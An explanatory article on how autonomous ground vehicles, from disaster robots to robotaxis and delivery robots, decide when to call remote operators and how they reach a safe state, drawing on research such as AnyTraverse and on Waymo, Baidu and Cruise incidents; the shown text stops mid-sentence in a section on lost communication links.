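# Autonomous ground vehicles and remote operators: handing over in unforeseen conditions and learning to need less help

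## Unforeseen conditions and the remote operator

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle or robot with no driver on board. The term is military, but it also fits robotaxis and the small wheeled robots that deliver restaurant meals. Software drives these machines most of the time. Occasionally one encounters conditions that its designers did not foresee, and a remote operator then advises the software or drives the vehicle over a communication link. Both kinds of help are called remote operation.

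Suppose a ground robot is carrying medical supplies through a town the morning after a hurricane. Before the storm, its software learned to tell road from grass and to prefer driving on road, but mud now covers the street. The software may mistake the street for open ground and turn the robot away from the only firm route, or it may label the street correctly and send the robot into mud deep enough to trap it. In *Robot navigation from human demonstration*, Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment (2022) start from a similar case, with roads under mud or sand after a hurricane. They warn that many navigation cues will then be missing, unreliable or misleading, and that behaviour learned earlier could be dangerous.

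### How the vehicle drives itself

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) divides the operation of an automated car into three steps: sense, plan and act. An older study for the US Army, the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), divides the same chain more finely. Perception software turns sensor data into a map of the surroundings. Navigation software works out where the vehicle is and which way it points by combining satellite positioning with motion sensors and a count of wheel turns. One planning module sets the destination, another picks a route to it, and a third chooses the path from moment to moment. A final layer turns that path into motor commands. Learning is not a separate part of this scheme because any of the other parts can include it.

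The robot that Wigness and colleagues used combines two learned parts with conventional planning and control. The first learned part is a classifier that labels each pixel of a camera image as road, grass and so on. The software projects these labels onto a grid map of the ground, alongside the obstacles that a laser scanner finds. The second is a list of numerical weights used to score every cell of the grid. The weights come from inverse optimal control, a method that infers from a few demonstrations (recorded stretches of human driving) what the driver was trying to achieve. An ordinary search algorithm then finds the path with the best total score, and the control software follows it.

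So the robot can drive into the mud even when its search and steering work correctly, either because the classifier gave the street the wrong label or because the right label carries an out-of-date score. Some developers now train a single neural network as the vehicle's policy, the rule that turns what the vehicle senses into what it does, which makes such errors harder to diagnose.

Mud was a known weakness well before neural networks did the labelling. The National Research Council reported in 2002 that sensors could detect mud only in some cases, that they could detect standing water but not measure its depth, and that bad weather weakened the cues that distinguish an unpaved road from its surroundings.

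### Three kinds of unforeseen condition

"Unforeseen" covers at least three different problems, and a builder has to repair them in different places.

One kind of unforeseen condition is an unfamiliar scene, such as a type of terrain for which the classifier has no label or a construction site missing from the map. This is the simplest form of distribution shift, the machine-learning term for a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it encounters in use. The fix is mostly to improve perception by adding new labels and example pictures.

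Terrain can also become safer or more dangerous to drive on while looking much the same. In an interview with Baker in *Follow my robot*, John Rogers of the US Army Research Laboratory, one of Wigness's co-authors, gave the example of a flood that alters the terrain, so that a robot drives on the wrong ground or avoids ground that is now safer. The classifier may still correctly label a strip of land as grass, but the score attached to grass is now wrong. This is also distribution shift, but the change is in how the terrain affects a wheel and may hardly show in the image, so a check for unusual images could miss it. The hurricane road may well involve both kinds of shift, since Wigness and colleagues mention changes to its appearance and to how well a vehicle can cross it.

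Changed meaning is probably the more worrying of the two, because the vehicle is less likely to notice it. Speaking about remote assistance in general, Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of automated vehicles, told AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls for help are a cost concern for a company but not a safety problem in themselves. The danger is that a vehicle fails to call when it should because its software does not detect that it needs help.

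Unforeseen conditions also include tasks that nobody planned for. Wigness and colleagues point out that a disaster may push a robot into roles its designers never considered, and that no one can prepare it for all of them. Rogers gave a military example in Route Fifty's *Robots learn by 'following the leader'* (2018). A robot has learned to stay on the road and off the grass, but its team now needs it to keep out of a sniper's field of view. The terrain is the same but the team's goal is different, and the robot cannot learn this from better cameras. A person has to give the new instruction or demonstrate it.

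Designers try to limit all this in advance by writing down an operational design domain: the roads, weather, speeds, hours and other conditions for which they built the autonomy. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a set of rules for autonomous vehicles that the state approved in April 2026, defines the term. Unforeseen conditions can occur inside this domain, and the software may be familiar with some conditions outside it. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) notes that local authorities may ban automated vehicles from road works. Such a site lies outside the domain even if the software has often encountered traffic cones. The muddy street could pass a check against a written domain of "town streets, daylight, no rain", because the rain stopped hours ago.

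### What a person at a distance can do

A vehicle that cannot continue needs to reach a stable state, usually a stop, before anyone helps it. This state is called the minimal risk condition. California defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The remaining risk may not be minimal, because a car can be stable and stopped while blocking a live traffic lane.

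Human involvement then increases by degrees. In remote monitoring, a person watches information from the vehicle but has very little control over it. Majstorović and colleagues allow little more than triggering an emergency stop. In remote assistance, the operator supplies information, permission or a suggested path, while the vehicle's software still controls its motion. A person might confirm that a lane is open, or mark a way around a parked lorry. California's rules also let a remote assistant give the vehicle a revised goal, or alert it that it should enter a minimal risk condition.

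Teleoperation, or remote driving, is the most involved form of remote help, because the operator controls steering and speed in real time over the communication link. Whether the operator advises or drives also affects the vehicle's classification. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and a level 4 car drives itself entirely within its design domain. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) reason in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* that such a car stays at level 4 while a remote assistant advises it, but drops to level 1 or 2, where automation only supports a driver, once someone has to drive it remotely.

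The field does not agree on what "teleoperation" means. Majstorović and colleagues use it to cover monitoring, assistance and driving. *Tele operated Driving White Paper* (2021), from the connected-car industry group 5GAA, uses the near-synonym "tele-operated driving" for both assistance and driving. *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in FAME's EU-funded glossary, repeats SAE's decision to avoid the word because its meaning varies so much. From here on, "teleoperation" means a person driving over a link, since only this narrow sense is useful for discussing who controls the wheels.

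Job titles are also an unreliable guide. Tesla calls its staff "remote assistance operators", but Futurism's *Assuming Control* reports that the company authorises them to take direct control of a car in rare cases. Even researchers who share a taxonomy disagree about how to classify a technique in which the operator draws a path and the vehicle follows it exactly. Majstorović and colleagues count it as remote driving, while Colley and colleagues, who built a mouse-based version, count it as assistance. Comparisons between systems should therefore be based on what the operator's input does to the vehicle, whatever the label.

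### Three settings

Military and disaster robots face the least orderly surroundings. Wigness told Route Fifty that her team could not assume there would be road markings, or even a road, and that the Army could not collect the enormous labelled data sets used to train self-driving cars. In 2002 the National Research Council reported speeds of 10 to 40 mph for experimental vehicles on dry, fairly flat unpaved roads. Wigness and colleagues mention that a robot might also have to account for staying within radio range when it chooses a path. People and equipment are scarce as well, so an operator who spends an hour on a stuck robot after an earthquake is unavailable to others who need help.

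Robotaxis have maps, lane markings and far more data, and they carry passengers in fast traffic. In 2002 the National Research Council doubted that a UGV could reliably drive for six minutes in moderate to heavy traffic without help. That judgement is now outdated. By March 2026 Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, had some 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is one agent for roughly 43 cars.

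Most of the industry's remote operators give advice but do not drive. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collects answers from seven US companies and singles out Tesla for letting its staff drive a car remotely, at up to 10 mph. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only a US-based Waymo team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

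Speed and delay explain much of this caution. The average one-way delays in the senator's report range from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. In the simulation by Colley and colleagues, traffic approached the road works at 120 km/h. A car at that speed travels ten metres in 300 milliseconds, while a sidewalk robot at 5 mph travels about two thirds of a metre. Drawing on earlier research, Colley and colleagues conclude that a remote driver can safely take over only when a vehicle is moving at less than about 10 mph or has already pulled over.

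Delivery robots mostly operate at the slow end of that range. The Avride robots described in PhillyVoice's *Robots to invade Center City sidewalks* (2026) travel at up to 5 mph and can call a remote supervisor, who takes a robot in trouble to a secure place. Low speed makes teleoperation easier, but the stakes are still not trivial, since each robot weighs almost 150 pounds when empty. Stopping can also cause problems. In MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*, a Chicago resident describes walkers stepping into the street to avoid the robots, and a councillor in Glendale, California, reports broken-down ones obstructing the pavement. A robot in its minimal risk condition may block the path of a person in a wheelchair.

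### The proposal: learn from the hard cases

In July 2018 the Army was planning a new armoured vehicle, the Next Generation Combat Vehicle. Rogers said that if it met unforeseen conditions that required teleoperation, "our approach could be used to learn to autonomously handle these types of conditions" (Brady, 2018, *Army researchers teaching robots to be more reliable teammates for Soldiers*). The vehicle would learn from each awkward stretch that a person drove and handle the next such stretch alone. This claim recurs in much of the later work.

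In Baker's interview, Rogers describes a soldier taking control of a misbehaving robot once or a few times after a flood, with the software adjusting after each correction. He also hoped that compatible robots could share what they learned, so that one soldier's correction would serve a whole fleet. *Army robots get driver education for difficult tasks* (U.S. Army, 2020) describes a new Army project with the University of Texas at Austin that also starts with human control, with robots first learning tactical behaviours through teleoperation.

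Rogers was right to say "could", because his team had by then tested the method only on a Clearpath Husky, a small robot with a camera view close to the ground, and on nothing resembling a combat vehicle. As the phrase "these types of conditions" implies, the idea also depends on problems recurring in recognisable types, as they probably do when one flood muddies every street in a district. If most problems occur only once, the vehicle will mostly learn about situations it will not meet again.

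Operators of successful fleets also tend to move their vehicles into new settings once the vehicles need less help. *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that the delivery company Coco announced a robot that no longer relies on remote human drivers, and that the same robot would leave the sidewalk to travel in streets and bike lanes at up to 13 mph. New settings bring new unforeseen conditions, so the fleet as a whole may need as much help as before even if each vehicle needs less on its old routes.

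Rogers spoke of teleoperation, which can fall without a fall in remote help overall. A vehicle that once needed someone to drive it remotely may come to need only a suggested path, but a person still has to be on shift to look at the scene and answer. Waymo is already close to that position, with very little remote driving and about 70 people on duty. The total amount of remote help is probably what matters to a commander short of soldiers or a company that pays for a control room.

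It is also the harder question to answer from outside the companies. A count of help has to include both the vehicle's calls for help and interventions, in which a person overrides the software whether or not the vehicle called. It also needs a denominator, such as miles driven under comparable conditions, because otherwise a fleet that moves to easier roads will appear to have learned something. All seven companies in the Markey report declined to disclose how often their operators step in. And if Koopman is right about silent confusion, calls could fall because the vehicle copes better or because it has become worse at detecting its own mistakes.

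## Deciding when the vehicle should ask for help

A vehicle calls for help only if a trigger in its software sets off the call. A trigger is a measurement with a rule attached, such as "call if the car has not moved for a minute". Koopman's worry about vehicles that fail to call is a worry about triggers, because each one responds only to certain signs of trouble, and a vehicle can be in serious trouble without showing any of them.

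### What can set off a call

With the simplest trigger, the vehicle compares current conditions with its written design domain and requests help when it has left that domain or is about to. This works well for anything the designers listed and the vehicle can measure or look up, such as heavy rain or a road closure announced the day before. It also prompts the request early, while the vehicle still has a good place to wait. But it misses conditions nobody wrote down, like the mud on the hurricane street. A rule such as "call at road works" also fails if the vehicle does not recognise the road works.

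With a progress timer, a vehicle can call for help without diagnosing the problem. It calls if it has covered too little ground in the last minute or if its planner keeps failing to find a path. A fallen tree or a software fault that no one has seen before will set off the timer, but a long queue at a junction will also trigger an unnecessary call. The timer fires late, perhaps when the wheels are already spinning in mud, and it never fires if the vehicle is moving steadily into a place where it should not be.

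Model uncertainty can give an earlier warning. A classifier usually produces a score for every label, such as 55% road and 40% grass for a patch of ground, and the software can ask for help when the highest score is low. This catches ground that falls between two known labels, but it works less well on ground that has no label. Many classifiers divide 100% among the labels they have, so a classifier with no label for mud must identify it as something else, sometimes with a high score. Developers can also train several copies of a network and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty, though copies trained on the same pictures can still make the same mistake.

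The vehicle can also compare the whole scene with past scenes and call for help when it finds nothing similar. This test may prompt a call in a flooded town even if every patch of the image has a confident label. But it also prompts calls for harmless novelty, such as a street decorated for a festival, and it can miss changes that barely show in the image, like those in Rogers's flood example.

All of these depend on the vehicle's own sensors and software. A human monitor depends on them less, or not at all, and can therefore catch mistakes the software cannot detect. A soldier walking behind one robot can do this well. At Waymo's ratio of about one agent to 43 cars, nobody can watch every car constantly, so an agent will mostly look at a car after an automatic trigger flags it, and is then no longer an independent check.

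### AnyTraverse: asking about what is new

*AnyTraverse* (Sahu, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a research system for off-road robots, uses two of these triggers. It is designed to call an operator only when the surroundings are new or an unknown object appears in the robot's path. It also shows how a vehicle might avoid asking the same question twice.

The operator begins by writing a short list of text prompts, each with a weight between −1 (impassable) and 1 (fully passable). For RELLIS-3D, a public collection of off-road images, the list was grass +1, bush −1 and dirt +1. A vision-language model, a neural network trained to relate pictures to text, then scores how well each pixel of the camera image matches each prompt, from 0 to 1. The team used an existing model, CLIPSeg, without retraining it. If the vehicle meets mud, the operator can add "mud" to the list on the spot, without needing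 labelled pictures. Different robots can have different lists. The team let a four-legged robot cross small rocks and gave a wheeled rover more conservative settings.

The software decides where the robot can go by multiplying each match score by its prompt's weight and keeping the product furthest from zero. For example, if a pixel matches "grass" (weight 1) at 0.7 and "bush" (weight −1) at 0.4, the products are 0.7 and −0.4, so the pixel counts as passable, with a value of 0.7.

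The uncertainty score uses the same match scores but ignores the weights:

uncertainty of a pixel = 1 − its strongest match with any prompt

The grassy pixel scores 0.3. A pixel that matches "bush" at 0.95 scores only 0.05, which is appropriate because the robot can already handle bushes without help. A plastic drum that matches nothing above 0.2 scores 0.8. The software averages these scores over a region of interest, the part of the image showing ground the robot is likely to cross soon, and calls the operator if the average exceeds a threshold the operator has chosen.

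Averaging uncertainty over a region can hide a small hazard, so a builder should check for this. Suppose a rock fills 5% of the region and has an uncertainty of 0.9, while the remaining ground has 0.1. The average is 0.14, so a robot with a threshold of 0.2 doesn't call for help, even though the rock may be big enough to break an axle. If the same rock fills 20% of the region, the average rises to 0.26 and the robot calls.

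The size and shape of the region therefore matter. Sahu and colleagues tested this by swapping regions between a four-legged robot and a larger all-terrain vehicle. With the robot's region, the all-terrain vehicle detected a drum too late to avoid it. With the all-terrain vehicle's region, the robot asked for help with a rock that was not in its way. A bigger or faster vehicle needs to look further ahead, so it will ask for help more often.

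The scene test runs alongside this. A second network turns the whole image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The software compares this embedding with the one from the most recent call using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. If the similarity falls below a threshold, the software treats the scene as changed.

When the scene changes, the software first searches its stored calls for a scene similar enough to the current one. Each stored call contains the scene's embedding and the list of prompts and weights after the operator's answer. If the software finds a match, it reuses that list. Otherwise, it calls the operator, who needs to supply only new prompts and changed weights, and the rest of the list stays the same. The software then stores the result and makes the current scene the new reference. If there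 is an unknown object in the region of interest, the software calls the operator without searching.

The paper's equation for finding a past match contains an error that anyone implementing the method should correct. It uses "argmin", which picks the stored scene with the lowest similarity, but the method described in the surrounding text needs "argmax", which picks the most similar one. After the first call, the store includes the reference scene, which has just failed the similarity test, so the least similar stored scene must fail too. The printed version would therefore never reuse an answer, and every change of scene would produce a call. The reported results show reuse, so the error is presumably in the text and not in the team's code.

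At a similarity threshold of 0.925, the system needed operator input for about 15% of frames in new surroundings, and for less than 5% once it had become somewhat familiar with them. Requests for help about new scenes levelled off, while those about the region of interest continued on difficult terrain. The reduction came entirely from storing answers, without retraining anything.

The result is also narrow. The memory lasts for one episode, so the experiment does not show whether answers from one episode would help in a later one. Most of the data came from recorded image collections, and similar scenes naturally recur in a recording of one forest. The team did run the system on two robots, including on a trail through a forest nursery near Bhopal, India, but left connecting its output to navigation and control for future work.

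Frames are also an awkward unit. If a camera supplied ten frames a second and the software checked all of them, 5% would mean a request every two seconds on average. No operator could work at that rate, so the percentages are more useful for showing a trend than for estimating workload.

More seriously, the experiment counts how often the system called for help, but not how often it should have. A stored answer is reliable only to the extent that the new scene resembles the old one. If an operator approved "grass" in the morning and the ground beneath it flooded by afternoon, the robot could match a similar image and reuse the morning's approval, and this mistake would reduce the number of calls.

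AnyTraverse's underlying map of passable ground is also imperfect. Sahu and colleagues measured its overlap with hand-labelled maps, on a scale where 1 is perfect, at 0.815 on RELLIS-3D and 0.834 on another dataset, RUGD. In their results, AnyTraverse outperforms only one specialised system, GA-Nav, and only on RELLIS-3D, although they claim in the abstract that it outperforms both GA-Nav and a second specialised system, OffSeg. This accuracy may be acceptable for a system that needs no terrain training, but some of its errors will have high match scores and therefore low uncertainty.

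### Rare problems and false alarms

With any trigger that uses a threshold, catching more real problems also means asking for help more often when nothing is wrong. This trade-off is worse than most people expect because real problems are rare.

A hypothetical fleet passes through 10,000 scenes, 10 of which its vehicles cannot handle. A sensitive trigger detects 90% of the hard scenes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. A stricter one detects 70% and gives a false alarm in 0.1%.

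| Trigger | Needed calls | Needless calls | Missed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (90% detection, 1% false alarms) | 9 | about 100 | 1 |
| Strict (70% detection, 0.1% false alarms) | 7 | about 10 | 3 |

Although the sensitive trigger has a false-alarm rate of only 1%, just one in twelve of its calls, approximately, concerns a real problem, compared with about two in five for the strict trigger. Switching from the strict trigger to the sensitive one adds about 90 needless calls and prevents two misses, or about 45 needless calls for each miss avoided.

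Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a miss. For a sidewalk robot that would only get stuck against a kerb, 45 interruptions may be too many, especially since frequent calls tire the operators. For a car approaching people at work in a closed freeway lane, 45 seems acceptable. A single threshold for a whole fleet is therefore hard to defend. The builder can set a lower threshold for calling at high speed or near people, and a higher one where a mistake would cause only a few minutes' delay.

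Combining triggers improves detection but also produces more false alarms. Five triggers with a false-alarm rate of 1% each could produce nearly 500 needless calls in the same 10,000 scenes, if their false alarms mostly occurred in different scenes. An operator can also give the wrong answer to a necessary call, as happened when a Waymo car asked about a stopped school bus, so even the nine needed calls may not all be resolved correctly.

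By this calculation, vehicles could get much better at handling hard scenes and still call for help almost as often. Suppose the fleet learns to handle half of its hard scenes, leaving 5 in 10,000. With the sensitive trigger, the total falls only from about 109 calls to about 104, because nearly all of them were false alarms. To reduce operators' work noticeably, the fleet also has to learn which strange-looking scenes are harmless. AnyTraverse does a little of this by storing operators' answers, so once an operator approves an odd but safe scene, the same question doesn't come up again.

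In practice, a company can directly measure only half of the table. An operator looks at every needless call and can mark it as needless. A missed scene produces no call and may leave no obvious record unless something goes wrong afterwards or someone outside the company sees it.

### When no trigger fires

A confident error is one that the software makes while its own measures of uncertainty stay low. The vehicle has a plan that scores well, so nothing prompts it to ask for help. Waymo's problems on freeways in 2026 are the best public example, though some of what happened has to be inferred from the record.

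Two incidents led California to ban Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways. On 5 November, three of the cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were carrying out a traffic break (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). In a traffic break, a patrol car puts on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass while a crew clears debris or an accident ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

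On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states as well. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that this was the company's second such pause since it began freeway service in 2025. On 19 November Waymo filed two safety recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over police hand signals. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Because Waymo owns all the cars, it can carry out such a recall by changing their software or restricting where they go, without sending them back to a garage.

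The clearest official account of why a car enters a closed lane comes from an earlier recall for much the same problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator, covers 3,871 Waymo cars and describes two groups of incidents. On six occasions in Phoenix in April, cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

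These closely match the hurricane robot's two possible errors, a wrong label and a wrong score, and neither necessarily makes the vehicle uncertain. A car that does not recognise a closure will pass a design-domain check, because it appears to be on an ordinary freeway. It is also making good progress, so a check for lack of progress would not prompt it to ask for help. Robotaxis often encounter cones, so a comparison with past scenes might well find a match. A car that swerves between cones to avoid another hazard is choosing the option it scored as better.

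The 26E035 filing does not state whether any of the cars asked for help, before or after entering a closed lane, so it is still an inference that they did not. Waymo's changes listed in the filing include "more Remote Assistance capability" for a car that has already entered a freeway construction zone. This suggests that operators could not do enough for such a car at the time, but it does not show whether they knew about the car.

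In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, describes construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and recalls that the car "sped up". Slade was frightened and gave his account after the event, and it does not establish what the sensors detected. But it shows how obvious the danger could be to a human monitor who was looking.

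After May, Waymo did more than improve its cars' recognition of cones. By 29 June, all its cars capable of driverless operation had software that gave construction zones more weight against other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down on suspicion is generally sensible, because it has a smaller downside than calling an operator and so can have a lower threshold. The company also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better. This advance information can keep a car out of a closed lane even if its cameras and software misread the signs.

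Learning from a known type of failure evidently did not eliminate it in Waymo's cars. Eight closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, according to the recall documents that Rivers describes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce cars' exposure to closed lanes, but that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later, on 9 November by Rivers's account. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV likewise says that the November incidents it cited came after an earlier restriction and corrective action. The public record does not show how much more often such incidents would have happened without the fix.

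Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, which were rare. The company gives more than half a million rides a week, so 11 events in 40 days is roughly one per 250,000 rides. The rate must be higher for rides that use a freeway, but a developer could still test a trigger on 10,000 recorded scenes without encountering the problem.

For now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. This is the crudest form of the design-domain trigger, and it works because the car needs only a map to apply it and does not have to recognise a closure. The DMV will reconsider once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Meanwhile, the company can continue freeway testing with a specialist behind the wheel, so each car again has its own human monitor.

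The hand-signal recall involves a different mistake, perhaps a more instructive one for designers. The car site AutoSpies describes a crash on 8 May at an intersection where officers were directing traffic. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. Waymo completed a software update for this on 6 November.

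The software had interpreted the signal correctly, but the instruction lapsed once the person who gave it was out of sight. AutoSpies mentions no call for help, and from its description there was little to prompt one, since an empty intersection is neither unfamiliar nor ambiguous. A better rule would keep the instruction in force until someone releases the car. The car would then stay still until its progress timer ran out, and an operator could look at the scene. A fairly crude trigger like this timer can catch a subtle problem if the vehicle waits by default.

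A vehicle can detect trouble and still fail to ask for help. In a filing on an earlier recall, NHTSA (2026) describes Waymo cars that slowed but did not always stop when they detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross on a higher-speed road. The software already had the information that could have triggered a call for help. In such cases, the builder needs to change how the vehicle responds to a given probability of danger, which is much easier than teaching it to recognise a new hazard.

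When the vehicle is wrong but confident, the builder has to rely on information from outside it. Lists of planned closures help, but they don't cover an unplanned traffic break by police. Reports from other people could cover such cases if they reach the company quickly. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) relays the Highway Patrol's account that several officers had to block the car with their cruisers, and that the patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident. The officers had recognised the problem at once but had no way to request help on the car's behalf.

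Other cars in the fleet can also provide warning. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on the same day in May, and three did so together on 5 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, so if a passenger or worker reports the first entry, that is enough reason to route every other car away.

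## Keeping the vehicle safe until help arrives, or when it cannot

While a vehicle waits for an answer to its call for help, its software has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to its minimal risk condition. The risk that remains in that condition may be unacceptable, though engineers and regulators often treat reaching it as sufficient. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for such a manoeuvre, from sudden ice to violent interference by a passenger. The best response depends on the reason and on where the vehicle is.

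### Five possible responses

Slowing down is the mildest response. It gives the sensors more time to collect data and an operator more time to answer, but it requires working brakes and some knowledge of the traffic behind. It is the wrong choice when the place itself is dangerous, as with the Waymo cars that slowed for a flooded lane but did not always stop. On a fast road, a slow car also endangers the traffic behind it.

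Stopping in place requires hardly any perception, so it is the natural choice when sensors have failed or after a collision. But it is suitable only where other traffic can deal with a stationary obstacle. Kröger and Brettin consider a stopped car less critical on urban and rural roads, where other traffic is slower, than in a motorway lane, which the car should leave quickly if it can.

On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan at about the same time, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The Republic describes passengers who were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of a ring road, with vehicles passing on both sides. Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions, no injuries and a suspected system failure that triggered safety stops. If so, the cars stopped as designed, but in doing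 so they obstructed busy roads.

Pulling over usually leaves the car in a better place but requires far more of it. The car has to know which lane it is in, find a free stretch of kerb or shoulder, and check for anyone beside or beneath it. A steering fault can make the car swerve as it pulls over. A shoulder with room for one car may be too short for several from the same fleet.

Backing out relies on the vehicle having just crossed the ground behind it. The vehicle needs a record of its path, a good estimate of its position and a view to the rear. The hurricane robot, with its front wheels at the edge of the mud, should probably reverse along its tracks. But once the wheels are spinning, reversing may dig them in deeper, and on a public road other traffic has usually filled the space behind.

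A vehicle can also carry on under tighter limits, which engineers call limping. It might drive slowly to the next exit and no further. This may be the only way off an elevated road with no shoulder, but it depends on a health check that reliably identifies what has failed and confirms that everything else still works. If the failure is in perception, the check may rely on the same faulty sensors.

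Moving a car that has already stopped brings new risks. Kröger and Brettin note that the remote operator could lose the link halfway, leaving the car somewhere worse, and that drivers who have adjusted to a stationary car may be confused when it moves. When staying and moving are both unacceptable, they suggest, the car probably should not have been on that road, and its design domain should exclude places where it cannot finish a minimal risk manoeuvre acceptably. Taken literally, this rule would keep robotaxis off many long bridges. It rests on argument rather than measurement. Kröger and Brettin worked through only five of their reasons in detail, in two brainstorming sessions, and did not quantify the risks.

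### The incidents in *When Stopping Fails*

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers rely too heavily on stopping. Its main evidence is a table of 11 entries, five from a 2024 California Assembly hearing and the rest from news reports and San Francisco city documents.

Seven entries concern vehicles that stopped or hesitated in the wrong place. About ten robotaxis froze together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. Several in Austin pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic. A food delivery robot got in the way of a fire engine, and in 2026 a robotaxi stopped near a mass shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew.

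The other four entries describe cars that moved when they should have stayed still or kept away. One drove away from police during a stop, and others drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. The collection supports a broader complaint than its title suggests: the cars often failed to work out what the people around them needed.

Tandon and colleagues sort the entries by whether perception, planning or control was at fault, and give seven of the 11 two labels. All the labels are based on outside accounts, without the vehicles' logs, so builders should treat them as informed guesses. For example, a car could block an ambulance because it missed the flashing lights or because its planner had no better place to send it.

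The proposed remedies follow the same division. Better perception would let a car recognise a police officer's gestures and estimate what they mean and whether the person has authority to give them. Better planning would let it act on a spoken instruction such as "pull over at the curb", after checking that this is lawful and safe. For control, the paper recommends remote assistance and teleoperation. The improvements in perception and planning would have given the California officers who boxed in a Waymo car a more direct way to stop it.

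These remedies are at different stages of development. One gesture recogniser that Tandon and colleagues cite was right almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but this was in controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. Tandon and colleagues did not test any of the proposals against the incidents in their table.

They describe the table as a small sample. It gives no total to compare its cases against, so it shows that stopping can cause harm, but not how often, and it does not count the collisions that stopping prevented. They also misreport an important case in the text, blaming a robotaxi's sudden stop for worsening a pedestrian's injuries when the car worsened them by moving again.

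### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

The robotaxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel ran over her about a quarter of a second later. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Then, 0.05 seconds later, it set off again to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, but she survived. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again. The car finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact, and only because her trapped body had made a wheel slip, which put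 the software into a degraded mode. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

After a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, its software made three mistakes before the car moved again, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (reported in Carrier Management, 2024). It failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so pulling over could have achieved very little.

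The car would have needed none of this information to make an ordinary stop, which is the main argument for staying still after a collision. At that point the sensors may have lost sight of whoever was hit, and the usual predictions about how people move no longer apply. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance and not moving at all until the position of every vulnerable person is clear, including anyone who might be under the car. Waiting even ten seconds would have let the remote staff see the scene before the car moved. They later described seeing the woman on the hood and hearing the bumps.

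Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. Complaints like those in *When Stopping Fails* are fair, but a company could respond to them by making its cars move too soon. The rule for clearing a lane has to make an exception for any suspected contact with a person, even if nobody answers the call.

### When the link drops

How much a lost link matters depends on who is driving. If the software is driving inside its design domain, it can continue, though it should avoid places where it is likely to need help. If the vehicle is stopped and waiting for advice, it waits longer. But if a remote operator is driving, the vehicle immediately loses its driver.

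The vehicle detects the loss with a time-out. The operator's station sends messages many times a second, and the vehicle treats the link as lost when none has arrived for a set period. That period has to be longer than the ordinary variation in signal delay, or the vehicle would keep stopping for nothing. It also has to be short, because the vehicle travels without a driver in the meantime:

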